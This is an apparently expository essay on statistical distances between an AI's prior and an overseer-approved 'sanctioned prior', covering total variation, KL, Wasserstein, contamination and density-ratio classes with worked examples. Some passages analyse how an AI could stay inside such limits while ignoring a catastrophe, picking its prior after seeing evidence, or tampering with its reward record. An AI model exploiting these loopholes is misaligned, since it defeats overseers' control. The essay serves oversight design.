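# Measuring how far an AI's beliefs stray from a sanctioned prior

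## Priors, sanctioned priors and five ways to measure the gap

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes how likely a person or machine considers each hypothesis to be before seeing some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence to produce a new distribution, the posterior. Two reasoners who see the same evidence and interpret it the same way can still reach different posteriors because their priors differ. The people responsible for an AI system that weighs the risks of its own actions may therefore want a say in its prior. They could write or approve a prior, called the sanctioned prior, and measure how far the system's own prior strays from it.

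Statisticians have many ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002), a review by Gibbs and Su, covers ten of them and gives examples in which the choice of metric changes how fast one distribution appears to approach another. Five measures matter here. They roughly agree on most pairs of priors but disagree about very unlikely hypotheses, which are the ones an overseer worried about catastrophes would examine.

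### From prior to posterior

Suppose an AI is considering an action that could turn out harmless, mildly harmful or catastrophic, with harm scores of 0, 1 and 100. The overseer's sanctioned prior gives these three hypotheses probabilities of 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001.

Now a monitoring program raises an alarm. Say it does so 1% of the time when an action is harmless, 10% of the time when it is mildly harmful and 90% of the time when it is catastrophic. These three figures are the likelihoods: the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data observed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

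posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / Z, where Z = Σ prior(h) × likelihood(h)

The products are 0.0090, 0.0099 and 0.0009. Their sum, Z, is 0.0198, and dividing each product by Z gives a posterior of about 0.455, 0.500 and 0.045. The alarm raises the probability of catastrophe from one in a thousand to about one in twenty-two. Z is the total probability of an alarm under the prior, so a small Z means the data were surprising. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, calls Z the evidence, but "evidence probability" is less ambiguous.

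Since the rule only multiplies, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, however many alarms go off.

### What it means to sanction a prior

A sanctioned prior is one fixed in advance as the standard for comparison. Drug regulation has a similar practice. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on Bayesian clinical trials. It asks drug companies to specify their priors before the trial and to be open about how they built them, especially when they borrow information from outside the trial, according to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026). *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a company can also use a purely Bayesian design if it and the FDA agree on the design's operating characteristics, roughly how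 often the design would reach right and wrong verdicts. A sanctioned prior for an AI would also come with a numerical limit on how much departure from it the overseer will accept.

That number is the radius, and the set of priors within it is the neighbourhood. *Neighbourhood Models Induced by the Euclidean Distance and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Montes, 2023) uses the general form, in which the neighbourhood is a ball containing every distribution whose distance from a central one is at most δ. Changing the measure of distance changes the shape of the ball and so changes which priors the overseer allows.

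The main reason to let an AI's prior depart from the sanctioned one is that the overseer's own numbers are not exact either. Statisticians have long handled this problem with robust Bayesian analysis, in which they update every prior in a set and report the range of posteriors. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) points out that prior knowledge never determines a unique prior, so some features of any single choice are arbitrary. *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 1997) gives further reasons to use a set: an agent may lack the time or patience to state exact probabilities, a group of experts may disagree, or an analyst may want to know what happens when part of a model is left out. These reasons also apply to an overseer, who uses the set to check whether the AI's prior belongs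 to it rather than to work out what the whole set implies.

"Reference prior" would be the natural name for a standard of comparison, but statisticians already use it for priors that a formal rule produces, usually when the analyst has little information. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) traces the idea to Harold Jeffreys, who came to think of such priors as conventions to be settled by international agreement, like units of measurement. A sanctioned prior is also a matter of convention, but it need not come from a formal rule, and it may contain a lot of information, such as an estimate that one in a thousand actions of a certain kind ends in disaster.

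### A limit or an audit, a belief or a policy

An overseer can use distance from the sanctioned prior as a limit or as an audit. A limit constrains the system while it is being built or trained. Either the training procedure penalises distance, or the designers choose a prior within the allowed distance. A limit requires a quantity that the designers can control during training. In an audit, someone estimates the prior of a finished system and computes its distance from the sanctioned prior. This requires only an estimate, but the result depends on how good that estimate is.

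The distance can apply to either a prior or a policy. A prior is a distribution over hypotheses about the world, while a policy is a distribution over actions, which for a language model are the texts it might produce. Almost all practical experience with distance limits in AI concerns policies.

The standard case is fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a trained language model produces text, receives a reward for it, and shifts towards text that earns more. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone makes the model collapse into a degenerate distribution. A widely used remedy subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence (defined below) between the new policy and the original model, or base policy. The policy that does best under this penalty has a simple formula, which *Aligning language models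 with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, gives as:

best policy(x) = base policy(x) × exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

This has exactly the form of Bayes' rule. The base policy takes the place of the prior, the exponential of the reward takes the place of the likelihood, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and his co-authors therefore call the base model a prior and the reward "evidence", which is correct within their mathematics. But x here is a piece of text. The formula has no term for whether an action is harmless or catastrophic, and this Z is not the probability of any observation about the world.

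So a bound on how far an AI's beliefs stray does not carry over to its policy, or the reverse. An AI that gives catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and one that gives it zero may both take the action if the benefit is large enough, and then their policies agree even though their beliefs differ. Two systems with identical beliefs will act differently if they have different goals. Beliefs and policy are still connected, since a language model's answer to "how likely is a catastrophe?" is part of its policy. But a penalty averaged over all the texts the model could produce might let that one answer change a good deal.

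Direct work on the beliefs of language models has so far consisted of audits. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) borrows a method from the study of human learning. The experimenters show GPT-4 some data, take its prediction, and use the prediction to make the data for the next round, leaving the model's weights fixed. They ran 100 such chains from random starting points. If the model treats the data in its prompt as a Bayesian would, which is a substantial assumption, then in theory its answers will drift until they amount to samples from its prior.

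Asking for the prior directly is simpler. In an experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two language models estimated the probability that the pilot was a man rather than a woman. In one condition, the average was 78% for people, 87% for GPT-4o and 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. With only two hypotheses, the gap between Claude's average prior and the human one is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.15, though no one had sanctioned the human average as correct. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), a more recent study of social bias, also infers a model's prior.

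### Five measures

The sanctioned probability of hypothesis h is s(h), and the AI's is a(h). S and A are the whole distributions, and an event E is any group of hypotheses, such as "the action does some harm".

**Total variation (TV)** is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

TV(A, S) = max over E of |A(E) − S(E)| = ½ Σ |a(h) − s(h)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, for identical priors, to 1, for priors that share no hypothesis. A TV of 0.001 means that the probabilities the AI and the overseer assign differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point on any question. Some authors leave out the factor of one half, so published values can be twice as large as those given here.

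**Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** works with ratios where TV works with differences:

KL(A‖S) = Σ a(h) ln( a(h) / s(h) )

KL divergence is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over hypotheses drawn from the first distribution. It is measured in nats, the natural-log counterpart of bits. The order matters because only the first distribution supplies the weights. KL(A‖S) is infinite if the AI gives any probability to a hypothesis the overseer has ruled out, and KL(S‖A) is infinite if the AI rules out a hypothesis the overseer has not. KL also fails the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

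**Wasserman-style robustness classes aside, the Wasserstein distance (W1)** needs an ingredient that TV and KL do without: a distance between the hypotheses themselves.

 
In the example the harm scores provide it.

W1(A, S) = the least possible total of (probability moved × distance moved) that turns A into S

W1 is the least work needed to turn one prior into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves along the harm scale. It also equals the largest gap in expected value between the two priors for any quantity that changes by no more than one unit per unit of harm, so it is measured in units of harm.

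The **contamination class** starts from a recipe for building priors:

A = (1 − ε)S + εG, where G can be any distribution at all

One measure of distance treats the AI's prior A as a mixture of the overseer's prior S, with weight 1 − ε, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight ε. The distance is the smallest ε for which such a mixture can produce A. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that a mixture with a given ε can produce A exactly when A(E) ≥ (1 − ε)S(E) for every event E. On a finite list of hypotheses, the smallest ε is therefore the largest value of 1 − a(h)/s(h), where a(h) and s(h) are the probabilities that A and S assign to hypothesis h. This is the largest fraction by which the AI has cut any sanctioned probability.

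The **density-ratio class** puts a bound on odds:

[a(h) / a(h′)] ÷ [s(h) / s(h′)] ≤ k for every pair of hypotheses h and h′

If the overseer thinks one hypothesis ten times as likely as another and k is 2, the AI's odds must lie between five to one and twenty to one. Wang and colleagues describe a more general version in which the analyst draws a lower and an upper curve and admits any prior whose shape fits between them. The single number k corresponds to an upper curve k times as high as the lower. The smallest k that admits a given prior is the largest value of a(h)/s(h) divided by its smallest value. The logarithm of this k is Hilbert's projective metric, as defined in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025).

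Contamination and density-ratio classes were introduced as sets of priors rather than distances. *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models* (Miranda, Montes and Destercke, 2019) shows that both are neighbourhoods under suitable metrics or near-metrics, so they can be compared with TV, KL and W1. ε is not a full metric because, like KL, its value depends on which distribution comes first.

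### Two AIs at the same distance

Two hypothetical AIs, Q and R, have priors that differ slightly from the sanctioned one. Q moves all of the catastrophe's probability to "harmless", which gives 0.901, 0.099 and 0. R doubles the catastrophe's probability by taking the extra from "harmless", which gives 0.899, 0.099 and 0.002.

| Measure | Q (catastrophe dropped) | R (catastrophe doubled) |
|---|---|---|
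| TV | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| W1 (units of harm) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KL(AI‖sanctioned), nats | about 0.0010 | about 0.0004 |
| KL(sanctioned‖AI), nats | infinite | about 0.0003 |
| Smallest ε | 1 | about 0.0011 |
| Smallest k | infinite | about 2 |

TV and W1 are the same for Q and R. Each AI has moved 0.001 of probability across the full 100 units of the harm scale, so W1 is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Neither measure depends on the direction of the move, but expected harm does. It is 0.199 under the sanctioned prior, 0.099 under Q and 0.299 under R. Q errs towards recklessness, which no alarm will ever correct, while R errs towards caution.

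The tie is exact only because of how the example is built; if R tripled the catastrophe's probability, its TV would be twice as large. But the asymmetry behind it is general. Deleting a hypothesis adds at most that hypothesis's original probability to TV, so ignoring a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe can never add more than 0.001, while exaggerating the same catastrophe can add almost 1.

With KL, the result depends on the order of the arguments. KL(AI‖sanctioned) averages over the AI's beliefs, and Q gives the catastrophe no weight, so the catastrophe drops out of the sum. That leaves 0.901 × ln(0.901/0.900), or about 0.0010, which is larger than R's figure, but a radius of 0.002 would allow both. KL(sanctioned‖AI) averages over the overseer's beliefs, so it includes the ratio 0.001/0 and is infinite. The penalty in fine-tuning puts the trained system first and the base policy second, so an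 overseer who copied that formula from policies to priors would get the order that makes Q look harmless.

The smallest ε for Q is 1, the maximum, because any mixture that includes some of the sanctioned prior gives catastrophe some probability, and Q gives it none. The smallest ε for R is about 0.0011, because R lowers the probability of "harmless" only from 0.900 to 0.899. R's k is about 2, since its odds of catastrophe against "harmless" are about twice the sanctioned odds. Q has no finite k because its odds are zero.

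### How the measures bound one another

Some of these quantities place a ceiling on others. The best known relation is Pinsker's inequality, which both Sprungk and Montes state:

2 × TV² ≤ KL

A small KL, in either order, therefore guarantees a small TV. For Q, the upper limit on TV is √(0.0010/2), or about 0.022, and the true value is 0.001. TV also limits KL, but that limit depends on the sanctioned probability of the rarest hypothesis. Montes gives KL(A‖S) ≤ 4 × TV² / (smallest sanctioned probability), which is 0.004 here. If the sanctioned prior had put the catastrophe at one in a billion, the limit for the same TV would be a million times higher.

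For W1 the relation is

W1 ≤ D × TV

where D is the diameter, the greatest distance between any two hypotheses. Sprungk states it for any bounded scale. Q and R both reach the ceiling exactly, at 100 × 0.001. An AI that moved 0.001 from "harmless" to "mildly harmful" would have the same TV and a W1 of only 0.001, a hundredth as much. W1 does then separate large mistakes from small ones, provided that the harm scale is right.

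The contamination class with a given ε lies inside the TV ball of radius ε. If A = (1 − ε)S + εG, then A(E) − S(E) = ε × (G(E) − S(E)) for every event E, and two probabilities differ by at most 1. The TV ball is strictly larger. At a radius of 0.001 it contains both Q and R, while the contamination class contains neither, although R is just outside it.

Montes ranks the neighbourhoods at equal radius and finds that the TV ball is larger than the contamination class, which is larger than the class that bounds odds. That last class sets its limit as a factor of 1 − δ, so k is 1/(1 − δ). KL and TV have no fixed order, except that the TV ball fits inside the KL ball when the radius is at most a quarter of the smallest sanctioned probability. These comparisons assume that no prior in any of the neighbourhoods gives a hypothesis probability zero. In the example, this requires a TV radius below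 0.001, which would also exclude Q. An overseer can always exclude deletion by choosing a TV radius smaller than the rarest probability that matters, but the radius must shrink with every rarer hazard on the list.

A bound on k is the strictest of the five. It implies that ε is at most 1 − 1/k and that KL is at most ln k in both orders. For TV, *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) proves a sharper ceiling, which is (√k − 1)/(√k + 1) in the notation used here. A bound on TV or W1 puts a ceiling on k only if it is tight enough to rule out deleting any hypothesis. A TV radius of 0.001 or a W1 radius of 0.1 is too loose, since both allow Q, whose k is infinite. But the ceilings implied by a bound on k are also loose. With k at 2, the AI's TV could be as high as 0.17, far above R's 0.001. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.001 through k alone, the overseer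 would have to set k at about 1.004, and the AI could then not differ by even half a percent on the odds between any two hypotheses.

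## The case for contamination classes and total variation

Contamination classes and total variation both measure how much of the sanctioned probability could be in the wrong place. The best argument for them comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which grew out of doubts about whether anyone can write down an exact prior.

### Why report a range

Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The prior has always been the input people doubt most. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) collects passages in which founders of Bayesian theory back away from its strict reading, under which a prior is exactly what a person believes, to whatever precision the calculation needs. Bruno de Finetti thought any opinion, and especially an initial one, "only vaguely acceptable", and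 wanted to know how the answer changes within a reasonable neighbourhood of it. In 1984 Berger made this doubt a formal assumption: "Prior distributions can never be quantified or elicited exactly", especially in a finite amount of time.

An expert questioned to elicit a prior can usually give only approximate figures. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, for example, would probably not defend that figure against one in nine hundred. Robust Bayesians therefore report the range of posteriors produced by all the priors close to the engineer's. A narrow range means that the conclusion does not depend on the details of the prior that the engineer could not specify, but if the range is wide, the evidence cannot settle the question without a better prior.

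Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, gives an example in which the posterior probability varies little across a class of priors. A child scores 115 on an intelligence test, and the examiner wants to know whether the child's true ability is above the average of 100. The examiner's prior is a bell curve centered on 100, and the examiner allows that 10% of it may be wrong but keeps its peak and median at 100. Given this score, every prior in that class puts the probability of above-average ability between 0.89 and 0.91.

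The 10% in this example is the ε of a contamination class. According to Sivaganesan, Peter Huber in 1973 first worked out the range of posterior probabilities when the contaminating distribution can be anything. Berger and Berliner developed the idea in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (1986) and gave ε its usual interpretation as the amount of error the analyst considers possible in the elicited prior.

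*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) reproduces Berger's 1994 list of what a good class of priors should offer. The class should be easy to elicit, interpret and compute with, big enough to reflect people's real uncertainty, and extendable to problems with many dimensions. Contamination classes do well on ease of use. An overseer can set ε by asking an expert how much of a prior might be wrong in some way the expert cannot describe. TV is about as easy to explain, since its radius is the largest error allowed in the probability of any event.

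Pericchi also distinguishes two readings of a set of priors. Under one, each prior in the set should be an opinion that a sensible person could hold. Under the other, only the set's upper and lower probabilities matter, and individual priors can be absurd. A statistician who reports a range may choose either reading, but an overseer has less freedom because the AI will actually hold one of the priors in the set. The overseer therefore has to ask both how wide the range is and whether the worst prior in the neighbourhood would be tolerable in a running system.

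### The exact range for a contamination class

Suppose a better monitor replaces the one in the earlier example. It raises an alarm for 0.1% of harmless actions, 1% of mildly harmful ones and all catastrophic ones, so the likelihoods are 0.001, 0.01 and 1. The sanctioned prior is still 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.00090, 0.00099 and 0.00100, which sum to Z = 0.00289. The sanctioned posterior for catastrophe is therefore 0.00100/0.00289, or 0.346.

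Now let the AI's prior be any mixture (1 − ε)S + εG. Call the event of interest E and its sanctioned posterior probability p, so that the hypotheses in E contribute Z × p to the total Z. Under the mixture, the posterior probability of E is

[(1 − ε)Zp + u] / [(1 − ε)Z + u + v]

Here u is ε times the sum of g(h) × likelihood(h) over the hypotheses in E, and v is the same quantity for the hypotheses outside E. The fraction rises with u and falls with v. The contaminant that raises it most therefore puts nothing outside E and all of its mass on the hypothesis in E with the highest likelihood. The contaminant that lowers it most puts everything on the hypothesis outside E with the highest likelihood. If those two likelihoods are L_in and L_out, the limits are

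highest = [(1 − ε)Zp + εL_in] / [(1 − ε)Z + εL_in]

lowest = (1 − ε)Zp / [(1 − ε)Z + εL_out]

Sprungk states both in an equivalent form. They are exact, in the sense that some prior in the class reaches each of them.

With ε at 0.01, the highest posterior for catastrophe is (0.00099 + 0.01)/(0.0028611 + 0.01), or 0.855. The lowest is 0.00099/(0.0028611 + 0.0001), or 0.334. The sanctioned value of 0.346 is near the bottom of this range.

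A formula in Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, explains the lopsidedness. When the prior is a mixture, the posterior is a mixture of the same two parts, reweighted by how well each part predicted the data. The sanctioned prior gave the alarm a probability of 0.00289. A contaminant entirely on catastrophe gave it a probability of 1, about 346 times as much, so its share rises from 1% of the prior to 78% of the posterior. The contaminant that most reduces the probability of catastrophe is entirely on "mildly harmful", which gave the alarm a probability of 0.01, about three and a half times the sanctioned figure. Its share rises from 1% to 3.4%, and the posterior probability of catastrophe falls by that same fraction, 3.4%, of its original value.

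This is the class's most attractive property for an overseer. If ε is at most 0.01, every prior in the class gives catastrophe a probability of at least a third after the alarm. The upper bound is less reassuring. If the AI should halt when the probability passes one half, it would carry on under the sanctioned prior but halt under some others in the class. The overseer would have to cut ε to about 0.0009 to ensure that it carries on under all of them.

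The exact formulas are worth using because general-purpose bounds can be very loose. Sprungk also derives a simpler guarantee that no prior in the class moves any posterior probability by more than 2ε/Z. In the example, this bound is 6.9, which is uninformative because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

Most of the rise in the highest posterior happens while ε is tiny. Increasing ε from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.51 to the posterior, and increasing it from 0.01 to 1 adds only 0.15 more. The slope at ε = 0 is about 226, so a straight line drawn from there would predict an impossible posterior of 2.6 at ε = 0.01, but the true curve has already flattened by then. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2016), in *The Prior Influence Function in Variational Bayes*, found the same shape in a simulated hierarchical model whose true parameters they had placed far from the prior. Their method estimates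 the effect of any chosen contaminant without refitting the model, so checking a large model takes little compute. But they warn that when prior and data conflict, the slope at zero badly overstates the effect of replacing the prior altogether.

Berger and Berliner also proposed that an analyst who needs a single answer should look at the data and then pick the prior in the class that made those data most probable. In the example, that prior puts the whole contaminant on catastrophe and gives 0.855, the top of the range. A statistician might like this procedure because it lets surprising data correct a poor prior. For an AI under oversight, it would be a loophole, because an AI that can choose its prior after seeing the evidence can justify conclusions far from the ones the overseer expected while staying inside the approved class. If the prior is to work as a limit, the AI has to settle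 on one member of the class before seeing the evidence.

### What a total variation ball adds

If we replace ε = 0.01 with a TV radius of 0.01, the posterior for catastrophe ranges from 0 to 0.860, and the upper end hardly changes. The AI reaches that upper end by moving 0.01 of prior probability to catastrophe from "mildly harmful", the rival hypothesis that best explains the alarm. A contaminated prior can't take probability from just one hypothesis, because it must shrink every sanctioned probability in the same proportion.

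The lower end of the range for the catastrophe's probability falls to zero because the radius of the total variation ball is ten times the sanctioned probability, so the ball includes priors like that of Q, the hypothetical AI that dropped the catastrophe. A contaminated prior keeps at least (1 − ε) of every sanctioned probability, so it can't delete a sanctioned hypothesis, though it can add ones that the overseer never thought of.

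| Radius | Posterior for catastrophe, contamination class | Posterior for catastrophe, TV ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.345 to 0.443 | 0.209 to 0.443 |
| 0.001 | 0.345 to 0.514 | 0 to 0.515 |
| 0.01 | 0.334 to 0.855 | 0 to 0.860 |

Protection against deletion depends on how the class mixes its two parts. Al-Labadi and colleagues also study geometric contamination, which multiplies s(h)^(1 − ε) by g(h)^ε and rescales the result. If the contaminant gives catastrophe a probability of zero, the product is also zero, however small ε is. An overseer who wants the floor therefore needs a class that mixes by addition.

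A defender of TV could argue that contamination is not clearly the better measure because it assumes so much. At ε = 0.01 the AI may raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.01099, an elevenfold increase, but may lower it only to 0.00099, a cut of 1%. Nothing in the elicitation process justifies such confidence that the probability is not much lower. An expert who answers in whole percentage points would report 0% for a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. If the overseer knows probabilities only to that accuracy, the TV ball accurately describes the overseer's ignorance, and a lower limit of zero means that the evidence and the overseer's actual knowledge do not rule out a false alarm.

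Both sides seem right about their own purpose. A statistician describing uncertainty should not claim a floor that the expert cannot justify, but an overseer setting a limit need not describe anyone's uncertainty and may refuse to let an AI ignore a hazard even if its exact probability is guesswork. The asymmetry of contamination serves here as a safety margin, though it does not prevent an AI from exaggerating the hazard and halting too often.

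### How hard the ranges are to compute

Both measures are unusually easy to work with. Cozman describes the contamination class as the convex hull of the priors whose contaminant puts all its probability on a single hypothesis. Every prior in the class is therefore a weighted average of those few, and the highest and lowest posteriors always occur among them. With three hypotheses, the overseer needs to apply Bayes' rule only three times. The posterior probability of catastrophe is 0.345 with the contaminant on "harmless", 0.334 with it on "mildly harmful" and 0.855 with it on "catastrophic", so the range across the class is 0.334 to 0.855.

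The computational advantage also holds in larger models. For a Bayesian network, which breaks a large distribution into many small linked ones, Cozman reports that finding the range over a contamination class or a TV ball has the same complexity as an ordinary Bayesian update, if the class applies to the distribution as a whole. Giving separate parts of the network their own classes takes more computation, since a straightforward exact calculation has to try every combination of extremes.

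For TV, adding probability to one hypothesis means deciding where to take it from. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, supply a general upper bound that handles this:

posterior probability of E ≤ U / (U + V)

For a TV ball, U is the largest sum of prior × likelihood over the hypotheses in E that any prior in the ball gives, and V is the smallest such sum over the hypotheses outside E. Both are Choquet integrals, a kind of average that uses the upper or lower probability of each event instead of a single distribution.

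U might come from one prior and V from another, in which case no prior would reach the bound. Wasserman and Kadane prove that, under technical conditions on the set of priors, the bound is exact if and only if the set's upper probabilities are "2-alternating". This means that for any two events, the upper probability that at least one happens plus the upper probability that both happen is at most the sum of their separate upper probabilities. TV balls meet this requirement. In the example, U is 0.011, from adding 0.01 to catastrophe, and V is 0.00179, from taking 0.01 away from "mildly harmful". One prior makes both changes at once, so it reaches the bound of 0.011/0.01279, or 0.860.

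All of these results assume the likelihoods are known exactly, but an overseer rarely knows a monitor's false-alarm rate that well. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to uncertain likelihoods. How the likelihood is allowed to vary needs to be chosen with care, because some choices lead to brittleness, where arbitrarily small changes can produce any conclusion.

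### Wild contaminants and how to tame them

The standard complaint about contamination classes is that they admit priors no one would hold. If the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a length, the worst contaminant puts 1% or 10% of all belief on the one exact value that would distort the conclusion most given the data. An expert would reject that spike, so a range that depends on it may be far wider than the expert's real uncertainty.

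The usual reply is to restrict the contaminants. Berger and Berliner consider allowing only symmetric, single-peaked contaminants, or only those that leave the whole mixture with a single peak. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives ranges for the posterior mean and variance, as well as for probabilities, when the contaminant itself has one peak.

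The gain can be large. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, the central prior for an unknown quantity is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, a measurement has error variance 1, and ε is 0.1. Sivaganesan takes the interval with 95% posterior probability under the central prior and calculates how much that probability varies over the class. His figures are for mixtures that keep the central prior's single peak. The figures for arbitrary contaminants come from the exact formulas above.

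| Measurement | Arbitrary contaminants | Mixture keeps its single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.862 to 0.959 | 0.945 to 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.552 to 0.973 | 0.861 to 0.963 |

A measurement of 1 fits the central prior well, and with the restriction the choice of prior barely matters. A measurement of 3 is more surprising, and both ranges widen. Pericchi notes that neighbourhoods around a central prior generally give less precise results when data and prior disagree. This could be a virtue, since such a conflict is a good reason to trust the prior less.

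The restriction makes the mathematics harder, because the extreme contaminants are no longer single points. Sivaganesan shows that the prior that gives the highest posterior probability is a scaled-down copy of the central prior except on one interval, where it is flat. Finding that interval requires a search over one variable. The prior that gives the lowest may have two flat intervals, and the search can involve three variables. He also needs to cap the height of the peak to stop the contaminant from concentrating there, although he finds that the answers depend little on the value of the cap.

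A more basic problem for the overseer is that requiring a single peak does not narrow the range in the three-hypothesis example, which remains 0.334 to 0.855. The sanctioned probabilities fall steadily from harmless to mildly harmful to catastrophic, and so do those of the worst contaminated prior (0.891, 0.098 and 0.011). Shape restrictions rule out implausible spikes on a smooth curve, but a catastrophe is a rare, separate hypothesis, and raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.011 creates no such spike.

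To help, a restriction would have to apply specifically to the catastrophe. If the contaminant may give catastrophe a probability of at most 0.1, the highest posterior drops from 0.855 to 0.514. But the overseer must then choose and defend a second number, about the hypothesis on which judgement is weakest. This reduces the main appeal of the class, which was that a single ε would cover errors the overseer could not describe.

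### A total variation limit on a policy

The same arithmetic has a much worse consequence when applied to policies. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that maximises a reward which only approximates what its designers want. The designers require the agent's policy to stay within a fixed TV of a base policy they trust, measured over the whole future sequence of actions. The paper proves that any action this agent takes more often than the base policy does must be optimal for the flawed reward.

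Suppose an agent has three options and a TV limit of 0.05.

| Action | Base policy | Flawed reward | Best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person for help | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Do the task properly | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Tamper with the record of rewards | 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The base policy never tampers and earns an average reward of 0.62. The agent may move 0.05 of probability. Moving it from asking for help to doing the task properly would raise the average to 0.65, but moving it to tampering raises the average to 0.66, so the agent tampers one time in twenty. It would still do so if the reward for tampering were only 0.81. The agent gains nothing by splitting the 0.05 between actions, because total variation counts moved probability the same wherever it goes.

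The proof generalises this exchange. Suppose the best policy within the limit gave some suboptimal action more probability than the base policy does. We could then move a small amount of that extra probability to an optimal action. Removing it brings the policy closer to the base policy by that amount, and adding it to the optimal action moves the policy away by at most the same amount, so the new policy is still within the limit. It also earns more reward, which contradicts the assumption that the old policy was the best.

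Designers use a limit of this kind because they expect the reward-maximising behaviour to be bad, but under TV every increase in probability goes to exactly that behaviour. The theorem holds even when the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL because an action that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy at a finite KL from it. However, they find serious faults in KL limits when the base policy is itself learned.

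TV still limits the risk. The agent in the example tampers with probability 0.05, the most the limit allows, and no other event's probability can rise by more than 0.05. If the designers could accept that increase for the worst imaginable event, the limit would be adequate. But if they would accept a disaster only once in a million runs, the radius would have to be about one in a million. Useful improvements count against the same radius, so the agent would have almost no room to get better at anything. The theorem also describes an ideal optimiser that finds the best available policy. A real training run may not find it, so the result is more a warning about what optimisation favours than a forecast for any particular system.

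A contamination limit would not help here. The best policy of the form 0.95 × base + 0.05 × anything also puts the whole 0.05 on tampering. The limit ensures that every action keeps at least 95% of its probability under the base policy, but the danger in a policy lies mostly in what the agent adds.

The theorem does not carry over to beliefs by itself, because a prior need not maximise anything. The case for beliefs depends on whether something pushes the prior in a particular direction. Suppose training somehow favoured priors that made actions look safe. Of all the priors within a TV of 0.001 of the sanctioned one, Q's has the lowest expected harm, about half the sanctioned figure. Under a contamination limit with the same radius, the most optimistic prior lowers expected harm by only 0.1%, and an AI with that prior still responds to the alarm.

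## The case for KL divergence

Total variation counts a given shift of probability the same wherever the probability goes, so the agent in the last example could use the entire shift it was allowed to make tampering more likely. KL divergence depends on the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, so it increases only a little when a common action becomes somewhat more common, but becomes infinite when an action that had zero probability under the reference becomes possible. KL can also be interpreted in terms of evidence, and the worst distribution within a given KL of a reference has a simple formula, which economists and statisticians have often used.

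### What a nat measures

Suppose a clerk reports outcomes in a code that gives the shortest words to the outcomes most likely under S. If the outcomes actually follow A, KL(A‖S) is how much longer each report is, on average, than it would be in a code built for A.

KL(A‖S) is also the rate at which evidence for A over S builds up when A is true. The hypothetical AI Q, which gives catastrophe no probability, is 0.0010 nats from the sanctioned prior. If outcomes follow Q's prior and the overseer can see how every action turns out, each action adds 0.0010 nats of evidence on average. Reaching odds of twenty to one takes about 3 nats (the natural log of 20), or roughly 3,000 actions. Q is close to the sanctioned prior in the sense that an observer would struggle to tell them apart. Ho (2020), in *Global Robust Bayesian Analysis in Large Models*, defends KL limits on priors on the grounds that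 the divergence measures the information a Bayesian would need to move from one prior to the other.

The KL divergence between two language models' distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected KL at each token (word piece), given the tokens before it. If two models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, they differ by 5 nats over 500 tokens. For total variation, the sum of the stepwise values is only an upper limit on the total. Likewise, if the overseer and the AI both treat ten hazards as independent, the KL between their priors is the sum of the KLs for each hazard, so the overseer can see which hazard accounts for most of it.

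KL also doesn't depend on how anyone labels or scales the hypotheses. Its value is the same whether the overseer records harm in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars, so they can compute it without having to defend a harm scale.

### The worst case in closed form

Control engineers, who steer noisy systems, have long asked how badly a plan could do if their model of the noise is slightly wrong. Watson and Holmes trace how the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought this question, and earlier answers by the mathematician Peter Whittle, into macroeconomics around 2001. In Hansen and Sargent's version, an imagined opponent called Nature sees the planned action and then picks the distribution under which it does worst, choosing only from distributions within a set KL divergence of the planner's own model. A robust action is one that does best against this opponent.

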